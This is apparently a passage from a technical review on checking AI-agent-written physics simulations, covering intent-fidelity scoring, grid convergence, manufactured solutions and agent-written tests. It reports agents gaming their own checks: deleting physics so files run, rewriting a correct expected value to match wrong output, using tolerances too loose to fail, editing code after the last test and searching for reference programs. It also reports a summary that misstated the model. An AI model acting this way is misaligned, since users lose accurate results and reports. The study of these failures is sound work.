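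MarkovSim then writes a plan for the engineer to approve. After each step, it reads properties back from the model, or looks at a picture of it, and compares them with that step's stated objective. MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six problems. An AI agent stood in for the engineer, so the trial gives little evidence of how well real users would answer the questions.

### Rebuilding the equations from the code

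Errors in the equations are harder to find this way, because there may be no single setting to compare. In a test in *Solver to System* (2026), the best-performing agent, based on Gemini 3.7, judged a faulty solver for the wave equation to be valid. The code contained a forcing term that didn't belong in the equation. The agent missed this term and relied on the saved values, which it said matched the expected ones within tolerance.

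Song and colleagues avoid asking a language model for this judgement. Their method uses the fact that each object in a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equations or a known condition at the boundary. For heat conduction, the main objects are:

| MOOSE object | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | ρc ∂T/∂t, the heat stored as the material warms |
| HeatConduction | −∇·(k∇T), the spread of heat |
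| HeatSource | −q, heating inside the material |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | A mixed condition at the boundary |

MOOSE solves the equation formed by adding up the first three objects and setting the sum to zero. If the first object is missing, MOOSE solves for the final steady temperature instead of the warming, and the run still converges in a single step.

A program can therefore look up each object in a table and reconstruct the problem without running the simulation. The reconstruction lists the terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions, coefficients and domain, and whether the problem is steady or changes with time. The program compares this list with one for the intended problem. The table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the reference files for the team's benchmark, MooseBench, and objects outside the table don't affect the score.

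### The Intent Fidelity Score

The comparison produces an Intent Fidelity Score (IFS). Each item in the intended problem becomes a checkpoint j with a weight w_j, and

IFS = 1 − Σ w_j · fail_j / Σ w_j,

where fail_j is 1 if the generated file gets that item wrong and 0 otherwise. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4 and a wrong dominant term 3. The wrong type of boundary or initial condition counts 2, a wrong value 1 and a missing source 0.7.

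Suppose a user asks for the steady temperature of a wall heated from within, with both faces held at 20 °C, and the generated file leaves out the heating.

| Checkpoint | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduction term | 3.0 | Pass |
| Heat source | 0.7 | Fail |
| Fixed value, inner face | 2.0 | Pass |
| Fixed value, outer face | 2.0 | Pass |

The weights add up to 7.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7/7.7 = 0.91, above the 0.85 threshold for a good result in this work. But the computed wall is at 20 °C throughout, and the effect the user asked about is missing.

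The score depends on how many other items are checked. If the conductivity and the strength of the source are also checkpoints, each with a weight of 1, the missing source fails two checkpoints and the score drops to 0.82. In a version that changes with time, the time derivative and initial condition add 6 to the total weight, and the score for the same omission is 0.89.

The formula also has no checkpoint for a term that the intended problem doesn't contain, such as the extra forcing in the wave solver. But the software reports extra terms, so its developers presumably count them some other way.

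### What happened on 220 cases

MooseBench has 220 requests in ordinary technical language, covering heat conduction, elasticity, plasticity, flow in porous rock and the evolution of material structure. An expert wrote a reference file for each request. The requests state all the conditions and coefficients, which makes them clearer than many real ones.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, all from the first half of 2026. When the models wrote the files directly from the requests, the most common problem was a wrong or missing boundary condition, which occurred in 56 to 66% of cases, depending on the model. A missing or extra term occurred in 25 to 40%.

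The researchers then compared two ways of repairing the files. In one, the model received only the messages from running MOOSE, and in the other it received a list of differences between the intended and reconstructed equations. In both, the same prewritten code filled in missing technical settings. The percentages below are shares of all 220 cases.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran, IFS at least 0.85 | Ran, IFS below 0.85 |
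|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

With execution-only repair, about half of the files that ran were below the 0.85 threshold. Equation feedback reduced this to about a third. The criterion for running was lenient, since a file counted if MOOSE started solving before the first error, or showed no error within two seconds. Song and colleagues describe the files below the threshold as solving the wrong physics, but as the wall example shows, files above it can do that too.

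Execution-only repair sometimes made a file run by removing the physics. In one elasticity problem, the file referred to material data that it never defined. The model deleted the stress terms, which left no physics in the file, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0.

In a separate test, the researchers told DeepSeek V4 Flash to make the file run above all else, even if that meant simplifying the problem. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. One request was to simulate heat and carbon spreading through a two-dimensional steel part cooled by oil. The resulting file ran, but it calculated only temperature, and only along a line.

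Feedback accounts for only part of the improvement in the main comparison. In the equation version, the model first extracted a structured description of the problem and used it as a checklist, whereas the execution-only version started from a file written directly from the request. Another set of runs, without the code that fills in settings, helps separate the two effects. For Sonnet 4.6, the checklist raised the mean score from 0.744 to 0.800, and feedback added only 0.016. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the checklist added 0.069 and feedback 0.114.

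### Misread requests and wrong coefficients

The expert's reference file exists only in the benchmark. Outside it, a language model extracts the intended problem from the request, and the loop compares the generated file with this extracted problem. If the model misreads an insulated face as one held at 20 °C, the same mistake can appear in both. The IFS can then be 1 even though the simulation is wrong.

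The results above do include such misreadings, because the final scores come from the expert references, which were not available to the loop. The researchers also tried having one model extract the problem and another write the file. All four combinations of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had mean scores between 0.765 and 0.792, so using a second model made little difference.

Coefficients are a larger gap. In the main comparison, equation feedback raised the score for equation terms to at least 0.90 for all three models, but the score for coefficients fell:

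| Model | Coefficients, execution-only repair | Coefficients, equation feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.633 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.638 | 0.607 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.729 | 0.609 |

The overall score still rose because coefficients have low weights. Some of the fall in the coefficient score may be a measurement problem. In one published example, the file contained the correct diffusivity, but the scoring program read it as text instead of a number and marked it wrong.

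The method also can't check some coefficients. A MOOSE term may refer to a material property that the file defines elsewhere, perhaps through a chain of formulas, and the scoring doesn't trace such chains. To measure the effect, the team made 30 pairs of simulations, each with a correct version and one containing a deliberate error. All of them converged. Errors in the equations or boundary conditions lowered the score, but some wrong coefficients left it close to 1 even when they changed the result substantially. A simulation of a rod with twice the requested conductivity could therefore also score close to 1.

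A second measure, the Material Consistency Score, compares material values directly where the software can extract them from both files. Among 176 files where this was possible, 32 had a high IFS but a low material score. A model repaired nearly all the mismatches in a sample of 22, but only after the software had listed them by comparing against a reference file, which an ordinary user wouldn't have.

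The IFS doesn't cover the mesh, solver convergence or agreement with measurements. The reconstruction records the domain, but the listed checkpoints don't include the domain's size or shape, so a simulation with the wrong wall thickness could get a full score.

### Other simulation languages

The same approach works for other languages whose code resembles the equations. Song and colleagues adapted it to FEniCS, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito, reading the code without running it. On sets of 7 to 12 problems taken from each language's documentation, equation feedback raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's mean score in all four, by amounts ranging from 0.04 in Devito to 0.17 in FiPy. On another set of 25 FEniCS problems, the mean stayed at 0.779.

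OpenFOAM would need a different method, because its case files don't expose the equations in the same form. This limits how well the approach applies to fluid flow, where many agents use OpenFOAM.

### Choices that nobody made

All these comparisons assume that the request, or an answer from the user, settles the question. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when neither does. Its agent, JutulGPT, sets up models of underground flow in a simulator called JutulDarcy. The agent accepts a model once no known ambiguity remains and the simulation has run to completion. The team takes completion to certify that the model is physically valid, because JutulDarcy finishes only if the solver converges and mass balances within set tolerances.

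The certificate covers only the problem defined in the code. Lie, Torben and colleagues acknowledge in a later article, *Talking to your simulator* (2026), that a valid and converged simulation can "still answer the wrong question".

In the main experiment, a user asked the agent JutulGPT to simulate an oil reservoir with three layers of rock, four injection wells and three production wells. The user told it to ask about important decisions and state every assumption. JutulGPT asked about porosity, viscosity, well positions and other missing details, suggested a value for each and completed a ten-year simulation. It then described the model in three ways, and three new agents each tried to rebuild the model from one of the descriptions.

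| Description | Main differences in the rebuilt model |
|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for an exact copy | Different random rock properties, despite the same random seed |
| Technical report | Also incompressible fluids instead of compressible ones |
| Short journal-style summary | Also incompressible fluids, different well positions and a different reservoir shape |

All three models ran and produced plausible flow, but the change in compressibility had a large effect. In the original, water and oil mixed in an irregular pattern, while in the model rebuilt from the technical report, the water sank and ran along the bottom layer.

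JutulGPT had not chosen to make the fluids compressible. It called a function that made them compressible by default, and its log of assumptions didn't mention this. The paper says that none of the descriptions mentioned compressibility. But the agent's journal-style summary, which the paper prints, incorrectly states that the fluids in its model have constant densities.

People have the same problem. Lie and colleagues cite a carbon dioxide storage benchmark in which 18 teams got different results even though the problem description was unusually detailed. Setup choices that the teams didn't report affected the results at least as much as the ones they reported.

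As a remedy, they propose a checklist of everything the simulator leaves to defaults, so that the agent either records each default or asks the user to confirm it. Taverniers and colleagues already log the defaults that their fixed code supplies, with a reason for each, but their log omits the values that the language model writes into the file.

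## Mesh refinement and comparison with known solutions

Requests often leave the choice of mesh to the agent, too. The agent can test its choice by repeating the simulation on finer meshes. The pattern of changes in the answer gives an estimate of the discretisation error, even when the exact answer is unknown. Mesh refinement can't show that the code solves the right problem, so engineers also compare results with solutions known from other sources.

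### Order of accuracy and the grid convergence index

Suppose an agent computes the peak temperature of a heated plate on three meshes, halving the spacing h each time, and gets 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01. Once a mesh is fine enough, the error of most methods is roughly proportional to a power of the spacing:

computed value ≈ exact value + C·h^p,

where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Halving h divides the error by 2^p, and it divides the change from one mesh to the next by the same factor. The changes here are 0.12 and 0.03, so the observed order is

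p = ln(0.12/0.03) / ln 2 = 2.

With order 2, the error on the middle mesh is four times the error on the finest one. The two values differ by 0.03, which is three times the error on the finest mesh, so that error is 0.01. Subtracting it from 1.01 gives an estimate of 1.00 for the exact value. Engineers call this step Richardson extrapolation.

The grid convergence index turns the same estimate into a margin of error by adding a safety factor, usually 1.25:

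index = 1.25 × (0.03/1.01) / (2² − 1) ≈ 1.2%.

The agent would then report 1.01, give or take 1.2%.

The margin is an estimate and can be too narrow. In *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, Dovelos (2026) computed the electrical impedance of an electrode touching heart tissue, for which a very accurate value, 93.9503 ohms, was available. On meshes without extra refinement near the electrode's corners, the observed order was only 1.09. With a factor of 1.25, the index gave a range of 93.5687 to 93.9499 ohms, just below the true value. Dovelos notes that Roache reserves that factor for cases where the observed order matches the method's theoretical order, and otherwise recommends 3. With a factor of 3, the range contains the true value.

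An observed order that is too high is also a warning. *XRePIT*, a 2025 paper on speeding up OpenFOAM simulations with neural networks, tested mesh refinement on a flow driven by heating. The dimensionless average heat transfer at the hot wall was 45.976, 55.366 and 57.497 on successively finer meshes. The observed order was 5.34 and the index was 0.52%. Programs like OpenFOAM mostly use methods of order 1 or 2, so the coarsest mesh was probably too coarse for the formula to apply. Using an order of 2 would have made the index several times larger.

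An agent that loosens the solver tolerance to make a run finish can cause the same effect, because the solver may stop too early. If leftover solver error raised the last plate temperature from 1.01 to 1.02, the observed order would rise to 2.6 and the index would fall to 0.5%. The result would appear more certain despite being less accurate, and the range of 1.015 to 1.025 would exclude the exact value.

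### The same sequence from the wrong equation

The agent can't tell from the three plate temperatures which problem the code solved. If the edges of the plate stay at 0 and the agent entered twice the requested conductivity, as in the rod example, the correct setup would have given 2.32, 2.08 and 2.02. Those values also have order 2 and an index of 1.2%, but they extrapolate to 2.00. The agent would therefore report half the true temperature with a margin of 1.2%.

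Dovelos tested this by putting five one-line mistakes, one at a time, into a correct program for the electrode problem. The last column of the table shows the change in the result between the two finest meshes divided by the change at the previous refinement. A ratio between 0 and 1 means the results are converging steadily. For the plate, the ratio is 0.25.

| Mistake | Computed impedance (true value 93.95 ohms) | Ratio of changes |
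|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | 0.40 |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | 0.31 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | 0.45 |
| Weighting for the round geometry left out | 0.393 | 0.29 |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | 0.40 |

A refinement study would accept all five faulty outputs. A separate program caught them by comparing each output with a written specification of the problem and calculating guaranteed error bounds. High-order convergence doesn't rule out such errors either. In *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (2026), a different solver with swapped conductivities converged at an order of about 4, and the index gave a narrow range around the wrong impedance.

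Dovelos also had language models write three solvers from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one, an 88-line program that was correct. Qwen 3.8, a smaller open model, wrote the other two. One crashed, and the other set the electrode's voltage but never passed it to the equations for the interior, so every interior point stayed at 0 volts. The impedance it computed was too small by a factor of about 1.5 million, yet it converged smoothly with mesh refinement, at an order of 1.2. Three programs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

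### The method of manufactured solutions

Measuring the true error requires a problem with a known answer. Few realistic problems have one, but a programmer can construct a suitable problem by starting from the answer. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Choose a smooth function U to serve as the exact solution.
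2. Put U into the governing equation and work out which source term would produce it.
3. Run the code with that source and with boundary values taken from U, on several meshes.
4. Measure the error against U and check that it shrinks at the method's theoretical order.

For −u″ + u = f, the equation from the earlier example of a dropped term, a suitable choice is U = sin(πx), which is 0 at both ends. The whole calculation takes one line:

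f = −U″ + U = (π² + 1) sin(πx).

The table shows the peak, which should be 1, as computed by a standard second-order code with and without the + u term.

| Cells | Correct code | Error | Code without + u | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.048 | 0.048 | 1.160 | 0.160 |
| 8 | 1.012 | 0.012 | 1.116 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 1.003 | 0.003 | 1.105 | 0.105 |

Both codes have an observed order of about 2.04, but only the correct one converges to the known solution. Its error falls to about a quarter with each halving of the mesh spacing, while the faulty code's error levels off at 0.101.

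U has to exercise every term in the equation, but it doesn't have to be physically realistic. Roache criticises early accuracy claims for commercial flow programs that relied on simple textbook flows, in which the terms for fluid carrying its own momentum vanish. A bug in those terms would have had no effect. In two dimensions, a function of x plus a function of y has the same weakness if the equation contains a mixed derivative, because that derivative is zero.

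The test is very sensitive. Roache notes that a less accurate formula at a single boundary point may hardly change the error but can reduce the entire solution's order of accuracy from 2 to 1. The same U can test several kinds of boundary condition because it supplies the correct value, flux or mixture of the two at each edge.

### The Sandia blind test

In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), Salari and Knupp of Sandia National Laboratories tested the method on planted mistakes. According to Roache, Salari had written and verified a full fluid-flow program. Knupp then secretly altered it, and Salari tested the altered versions with manufactured solutions.

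Of the 21 cases, one was a placebo with no mistake, and several involved something other than the solution, such as a wrong time step or an error in post-processing. The tests caught all ten coding mistakes that would have affected accuracy, as well as several less serious ones. Several formal mistakes went undetected. Roache says they should have, because the method detects only mistakes that change how the error shrinks. For example, it would not detect a fault that slows the solver without changing the answer.

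The score of ten out of ten is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. It also depends partly on which mistakes count. According to the report's abstract, the method can identify any mistake that affects the order of accuracy, so it could miss one that makes the error larger without changing its order.

Later studies of single bugs agree with the Sandia result. *How to train your solver* (2021) reports that a faulty mass-conservation formula reduced the observed order to zero in a program that simulates fluid as moving particles. *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020) tested four planted errors in an electromagnetics code. With one of them, the code still converged to the right answer, but only at first order, and the slower convergence revealed the error.

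Like a residual from a second discretisation, a manufactured solution tests the code only against the equation as written. If an agent misreads the request and believes the equation is −u″ = f, it will calculate the source as π² sin(πx), and code that omits the + u term will pass. The test also doesn't cover the values in the actual case file or show whether an artificial outer boundary is far enough away. As Roache points out, the error from placing the boundary too close doesn't shrink as the mesh gets finer.

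A mistake in deriving the equations can therefore survive thorough numerical testing. Mundim describes a dispute involving such a mistake in the 1990s, when simulations suggested that two orbiting neutron stars might crush each other into black holes before they merged. Another physicist, Flanagan, found an inconsistency in the derivation of the equations. Correcting it reduced the compression, and the most recent simulations that Mundim cites showed the stars decompressing instead.

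### Refinement studies run by agents

Some agents now run these tests themselves. Wan and colleagues describe an engineering agent that writes code for manufactured solutions and their source terms, then runs the convergence studies. Somasekharan and colleagues include a mesh-independence test in their OpenFOAM system. The starting mesh is taken from an existing case or the literature, or generated by an agent.

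In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), an agent reruns the most demanding load case on a coarser mesh and compares the peak stress and tip deflection. If either changes by more than a set tolerance, the agent rejects the mesh. This takes less computation than a full refinement study, but two meshes aren't enough to determine the order of accuracy, so the same change can correspond to very different errors. If halving the spacing changes the result by 3%, the remaining error is about 1% at order 2, 3% at order 1 and 7% at order ½.

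Peak stress can also fail to converge. At a perfectly sharp inner corner, the standard equations of elasticity predict infinite stress, so the computed peak keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. An agent that refines the mesh until the peak settles would never finish. It would need to recognise the cause, then either round off the corner in the model or measure the stress elsewhere.

These systems show that agents can set up and run refinement studies. To estimate how many wrong results the studies catch, researchers would need to plant mistakes, as in the Sandia test, including mistakes in the equations and inputs.

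### Analytical limits, published values and measurements

Many problems have a simpler limiting case with a known formula. For example, a beam simulation should approach the textbook deflection when the beam is long and thin. *CFD Forge* (2026), a system for agent-run flow simulations, compares gas flow through a nozzle with an analytical reference. For supersonic flow over a step, it instead checks conservation and how the gas compresses, which provides weaker evidence.

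Formulas for limiting cases are often approximate, which can cause false alarms. If the beam formula is off by 0.3%, the measured error of a correct program will level off at 0.3% however fine the mesh. Cox (2018), in *Solid Mechanics Code Verification*, reports that tests of a Sandia program against inexact reference solutions often showed unsatisfactory convergence. An agent that doesn't know how accurate its reference is might try to fix code that is already correct.

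Published simulation results are available for more realistic problems, but they may not have converged or may depend on settings that the paper omits. Validation requires measurements, but Roache warns that a code with a bug can still match an experiment, especially if the comparison uses one overall quantity such as total heat flow. The experiment then appears to support the published model, but the match came from the model combined with an unknown error. Another team that codes the model correctly will get a different result. Roache says this has made it hard to reproduce results across programs that supposedly use the same turbulence model.

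### A research pipeline that had to compare its numbers

An agent can also have a reference available and not use it. *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026) describes a pipeline in which language-model agents choose a research topic from 11,083 physics papers, run quantum-mechanical simulations and write a manuscript. Before starting new calculations, the agents must reproduce published results in a pilot stage and compare the numbers.

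In one case, an agent calculated the magnetisation that electron motion produces in manganese telluride and got about 0.43, in the units physicists use for magnetic moments. The components that should vanish by symmetry were close to zero, and the agent rated its confidence as high. In a later session, with no memory of the earlier one and with instructions to look for faults, the agent found a published value of 0.176. The first result was 2.44 times too large and had the opposite sign, so the agent lowered its confidence rating.

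Huang also ran the pipeline in two reduced forms. An early version had no step for rejecting topics that the available software couldn't handle. It chose a problem whose underlying theory had been tested only on simplified models and wrote about 1,200 lines of simulation code with no suitable published result to compare against. Two later reviews refuted the main finding, and the run ended without a manuscript.

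The other reduced run skipped the pilot stage but kept all the rules and technical knowledge from the full run. The agent found the published value of 0.176 and copied it into its files. Its own simulation gave 0.066, but the agent never compared the two numbers in four rounds of review. When it varied one numerical setting, the magnetisation fell from 0.140 to 0.005, but the agent called this a broad plateau and kept its conclusions.

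Huang concludes that forced comparison was the safeguard that worked. The run without the pilot stage supports this, since it had the reference value, the rules and the reviews but still missed the discrepancy. However, that run left out the whole pilot stage, including several reproductions and their reviews, so it can't isolate the effect of a single comparison. The early version also lacked several other features. Each form of the pipeline ran only once, within one area of research. Huang also gave the full run some help, adding three general rules to its instructions after failed reproductions.

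Huang's later calculations indicate that the reference value of 0.176 is not converged and depends on numerical choices in the original study. Matching it would therefore not have shown that the answer was right. In related work, Huang had an agent rerun calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics, and it raised substantive concerns about the methods in about 42% of them. An agent that relies on a single published number should look for a second, independent one.

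### Several valid solutions

Some equations have more than one solution. At a bifurcation, a small change in a load or flow speed changes how many solutions exist or which of them are stable. For example, a small sideways deflection w of a slender column under an end load P satisfies w″ + Pw = 0 in scaled units, and the column buckles when P exceeds π², or about 9.87.

On meshes of 4, 8 and 16 cells, a standard second-order method gives buckling loads of 9.37, 9.74 and 9.84. At a load of 9.6, the column buckles on the coarsest mesh and stays straight on the other two. The deflection jumps between the first two meshes instead of converging gradually, so the formula for the observed order of convergence doesn't apply.

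Above the true buckling load, the equations allow the column to bow left, bow right or stay straight. A simulated column that starts perfectly straight may stay straight on every mesh, with zero residual and no discretisation error. But the straight solution is unstable, and a real column would bow at the slightest push. To find the bowed solutions, an agent has to add a small disturbance or start from different initial guesses.

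### Chaotic flows

In a chaotic flow, tiny differences grow exponentially until two simulations of the same problem no longer resemble each other at any given moment. If an error grows as e^t, an initial error of 0.001 reaches 1 after about 6.9 units of time. Halving the mesh spacing in a second-order method cuts the initial error to a quarter but postpones the divergence by only 1.4 units. Comparing the flow fields at a late time would make a correct simulation appear not to converge.

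Averages over a long period can still converge, so an agent should compare those. They carry a sampling error, which halves only when the run is four times as long. Suppose the values 1.16, 1.04 and 1.01 are such averages and the last two are each uncertain by 0.02. The last two averages could then be 1.06 and 0.99, which would give an order of about ½, or 1.02 and 1.03, which would show no steady convergence. The agent has to reduce the sampling error well below the differences between meshes before it calculates an order.

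An agent can check which equation the code solved even when the simulation is chaotic. *PoPe (Projection on Proper elements) for code control* (Cartier-Michaud, Ghendrih and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that recovers the equation from the simulation's output. The method takes the computed rate of change at many points and times, calculates each possible term separately, and finds the coefficients that best fit the rate of change. In a simulation of plasma turbulence, it recovered a coefficient of −1 to within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and gave coefficients close to zero for terms that didn't belong in the equation.

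In the rod with the wrong conductivity, T″ is −4 and the source is 8, so the same method gives the conductivity in the code as 8/4 = 2. An agent still has to compare that value with the one requested, and the method can identify a term that the code added by mistake only if the list of possible terms includes it.

### Accurate solutions of the wrong model

Most engineering simulations of turbulence compute the average flow and use a turbulence model to represent the effect of eddies. Each model has its own exact solution, and refining the mesh brings the result closer to that solution. For example, in the flow over a step that Somasekharan and colleagues studied, four turbulence models could give four well-converged answers for where the flow rejoins the wall. Only measurements or a much more detailed simulation can show which model suits the flow.

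*Assessment of Reynolds-Averaged Navier-Stokes Modeling of Jet Interaction* (2026) examines Reynolds-averaged models of the merging jets from an array of fans. In its mesh refinement study, the observed order of convergence for the air speed at one point was about 3. This result is evidence about the numerical error at that point, but it doesn't show how well the models describe the mixing of the jets.

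### Agreement reached by tuning

Agreement with a known value is much weaker evidence that a simulation is correct if the agent has adjusted the simulation to match that value. On a mesh of three cells, the heated rod had a computed peak of 0.89 instead of 1. Suppose a measurement gives a peak of 1 and an agent lowers the conductivity from 1 to 0.89 to match it. The coarse simulation now agrees with the measurement because the wrong conductivity cancels the mesh error, but on a fine mesh the peak is 1.125.

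In Huang's pipeline, the agent adjusted the method on one mesh and brought the magnetisation to within 10% of the published value. When it ran the same method on a denser mesh, the result was 70% off. The agent recorded that the calculation had not converged, and the manuscript disclosed the uncertainty. The agent would have missed the problem if it had stopped at the first match.

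## Tests that the agent writes for its own code

Huang's agents could look up a published value. An agent that writes new simulation code often has nothing to compare its results with, so it writes its own tests. It chooses inputs, works out what the program should return and compares that with the actual output. If the agent has misunderstood the problem, its expected values may contain the same mistake as its code, and the wrong code then passes the test. Wrong code can also pass in several other ways. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) counts how often each one occurs.

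### Seventeen finite-element tasks

A finite-element program divides an object into small elements and combines simple formulas for each one to compute how the whole object deforms. Hamdi and colleagues gave 15 language models 17 finite-element tasks, including metal bars that stretch permanently, thin plates that bend, rubber-like solids, glued surfaces that separate and three-dimensional structures that vibrate. Each task came with a detailed specification of the inputs, outputs and numerical method, so the models had to guess much less than they would from an ordinary user's request. Some tasks had several versions that supplied all, some or none of the supporting functions.

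Each model made five attempts at each task. A program counted as correct only if it matched a reference program on every input in a fixed set. From these attempts, the study estimates Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³, the chance that all three do.

Suppose three of the five attempts at a task succeed. There are ten ways to pick three attempts out of five. Every pick includes a success, because only two attempts failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%. In general, with c successes in five attempts,

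Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3)/10 and Pass³ = C(c, 3)/10,

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to pick three items from n. The estimates are crude for a single task. If the true success rate were exactly 60%, the two values would be 94% and 22%. Averaging over 17 tasks makes them more useful.

A high Pass@3 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the three programs is right. Someone who runs the agent once and uses the result needs consistency, which Pass³ measures. When GPT-5.6 Luna could run and revise its code, its Pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass³ stayed at about 38%.

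### Good programmers can be poor testers

In the first part of the study, the models wrote each program in a single response, without running anything. In a separate exercise, they wrote tests for the same tasks. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program that the researchers had prepared for it.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
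| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs, but only about half its tests succeeded. For two versions of the plate-bending task, all ten of its programs were correct and none of its tests succeeded. The reverse happened when the task was to write the shape functions of the Specht triangle, a plate element. The models got these formulas, which describe how the plate bends inside the element, right in only 4 of 75 attempts. Seven models had a perfect score for their tests of this task, but five of those seven never wrote a correct program for it.

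The combined score doesn't show whether a bad test rejected correct code or accepted faulty code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of ordinary software, measures the two errors separately. Four models wrote test suites from a specification, and the researchers ran the suites on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request. Depending on the model, the suites accepted the correct program in only 30 to 56% of cases and rejected 13 to 84% of the wrong ones.

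Claude Fable 5's test suites passed the correct program 56% of the time and the wrong programs 87% of the time. At these rates, a pass would be evidence that a program was wrong. The 87% figure is uncertain because it comes from only seven code repositories, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 99%. Fable 5 had also written a wrong program itself in each of these repositories, so its tests may have contained the same misunderstanding.

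Tests can also be correct but too few. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote complete test suites for 165 applications from their specifications. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning they passed on the reference program, but even the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the seeded faults. When the same agents wrote programs from these specifications, the programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so the agents mostly understood what the software should do. Their suites were often too small and left out the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

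### How 249 wrong programs got through

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code, using two harnesses (software that connects a model to its tools). SimpleAgent, which the team built, lets the model run Python and submit a program. OpenHands, a general-purpose framework, adds access to files, a command line and the web. In preliminary runs, some agents searched the computer for the reference programs, so the team isolated OpenHands from those programs.

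The six models made 1,020 attempts. In 94 of these, the agent submitted nothing, nearly always because it had used up its text budget. Of the 926 programs submitted, 249 were wrong, an accepted-but-wrong rate of 27%. The rate ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In all 249 cases, the agent had run some checks of its own.

The team sorted the weaknesses in those checks into six categories. A submission can belong to more than one.

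| Weakness in the agent's testing | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests leave out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube with sides of 1. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Agent takes general properties as proof | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver because its stiffness matrix was symmetric and it handled rigid motion correctly. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
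| Code and expected values share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both. The program failed four of five benchmark checks. |
| Agent changes the test to fit the output | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong result. |
| Agent edits the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated permanent strain. The accumulated strain, which can only grow, came out negative. |
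| Tolerance is too loose to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would pass. |

More than half of the submissions had both of the first two weaknesses. The right answer is easy to work out for a cube lined up with the axes, but testing on one misses some errors in the Jacobian, the small matrix that finite-element programs use to convert positions in a standard element into positions in the real one. For such a cube, the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries are all zero, so a program that swaps the matrix's rows and columns, or computes those entries wrongly, still gives the right answer. The error appears on a distorted mesh, where those entries matter.

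**A shared error in numbers.** Suppose a metal bar has a stiffness of 100 and starts to deform permanently at a stress of 100 (omitting units). The specification gives a hardening modulus of 25, which says how much the stress rises per unit of permanent strain. An agent stretches the bar to a strain of 2. The permanent part of the strain is then 0.8, and two calculations agree on the stress:

100 × (2 − 0.8) = 120 and 100 + 25 × 0.8 = 120.

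An agent that takes 25 as the rise per unit of total strain beyond the yield point gets 100 + 25 × 1 = 125 instead. If it uses the same reading to work out the test's expected value by hand, it gets 125 again, so the values match exactly and the test passes. Tests at other strains would pass too. Kimi K3 misread a parameter in a task of this kind.

When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Kimi K3 chose wrongly when it overwrote the correct stress. Claude made a similar mistake in the graphene project when it explained away a coverage rate that was far too high. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that develops code and tests together, such misjudgements accounted for fewer than 10% of failed cases. Most of the failed programs passed the agent's final tests and failed only the held-out ones.

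Late edits are the easiest weakness to prevent. Of the 15 cases, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission if the most recent run ended without an error message but doesn't check that the submitted program is the one the agent tested. A few lines of ordinary code could add that check.

### How far to trust the categories

The researchers read more than 20 of the agents' records and wrote definitions of the categories, which they refined in trial runs. Three language models then labelled every case separately. They gave identical sets of labels in 104 cases, and a fourth model chose the labels for the other 145. Agreement between the three models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 for the category of loose tolerances to 0.88 for late edits. Even where the models agreed, they may all have made the same mistake.

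The judges knew that each program was wrong and could see the reference program, so they could easily name an input that the agent should have tested. The percentages also cover only failed submissions. Nobody labelled the 677 correct ones, and agents may have tested many of those just as narrowly. The figures therefore can't show how much the error rate would fall if agents tested more widely.

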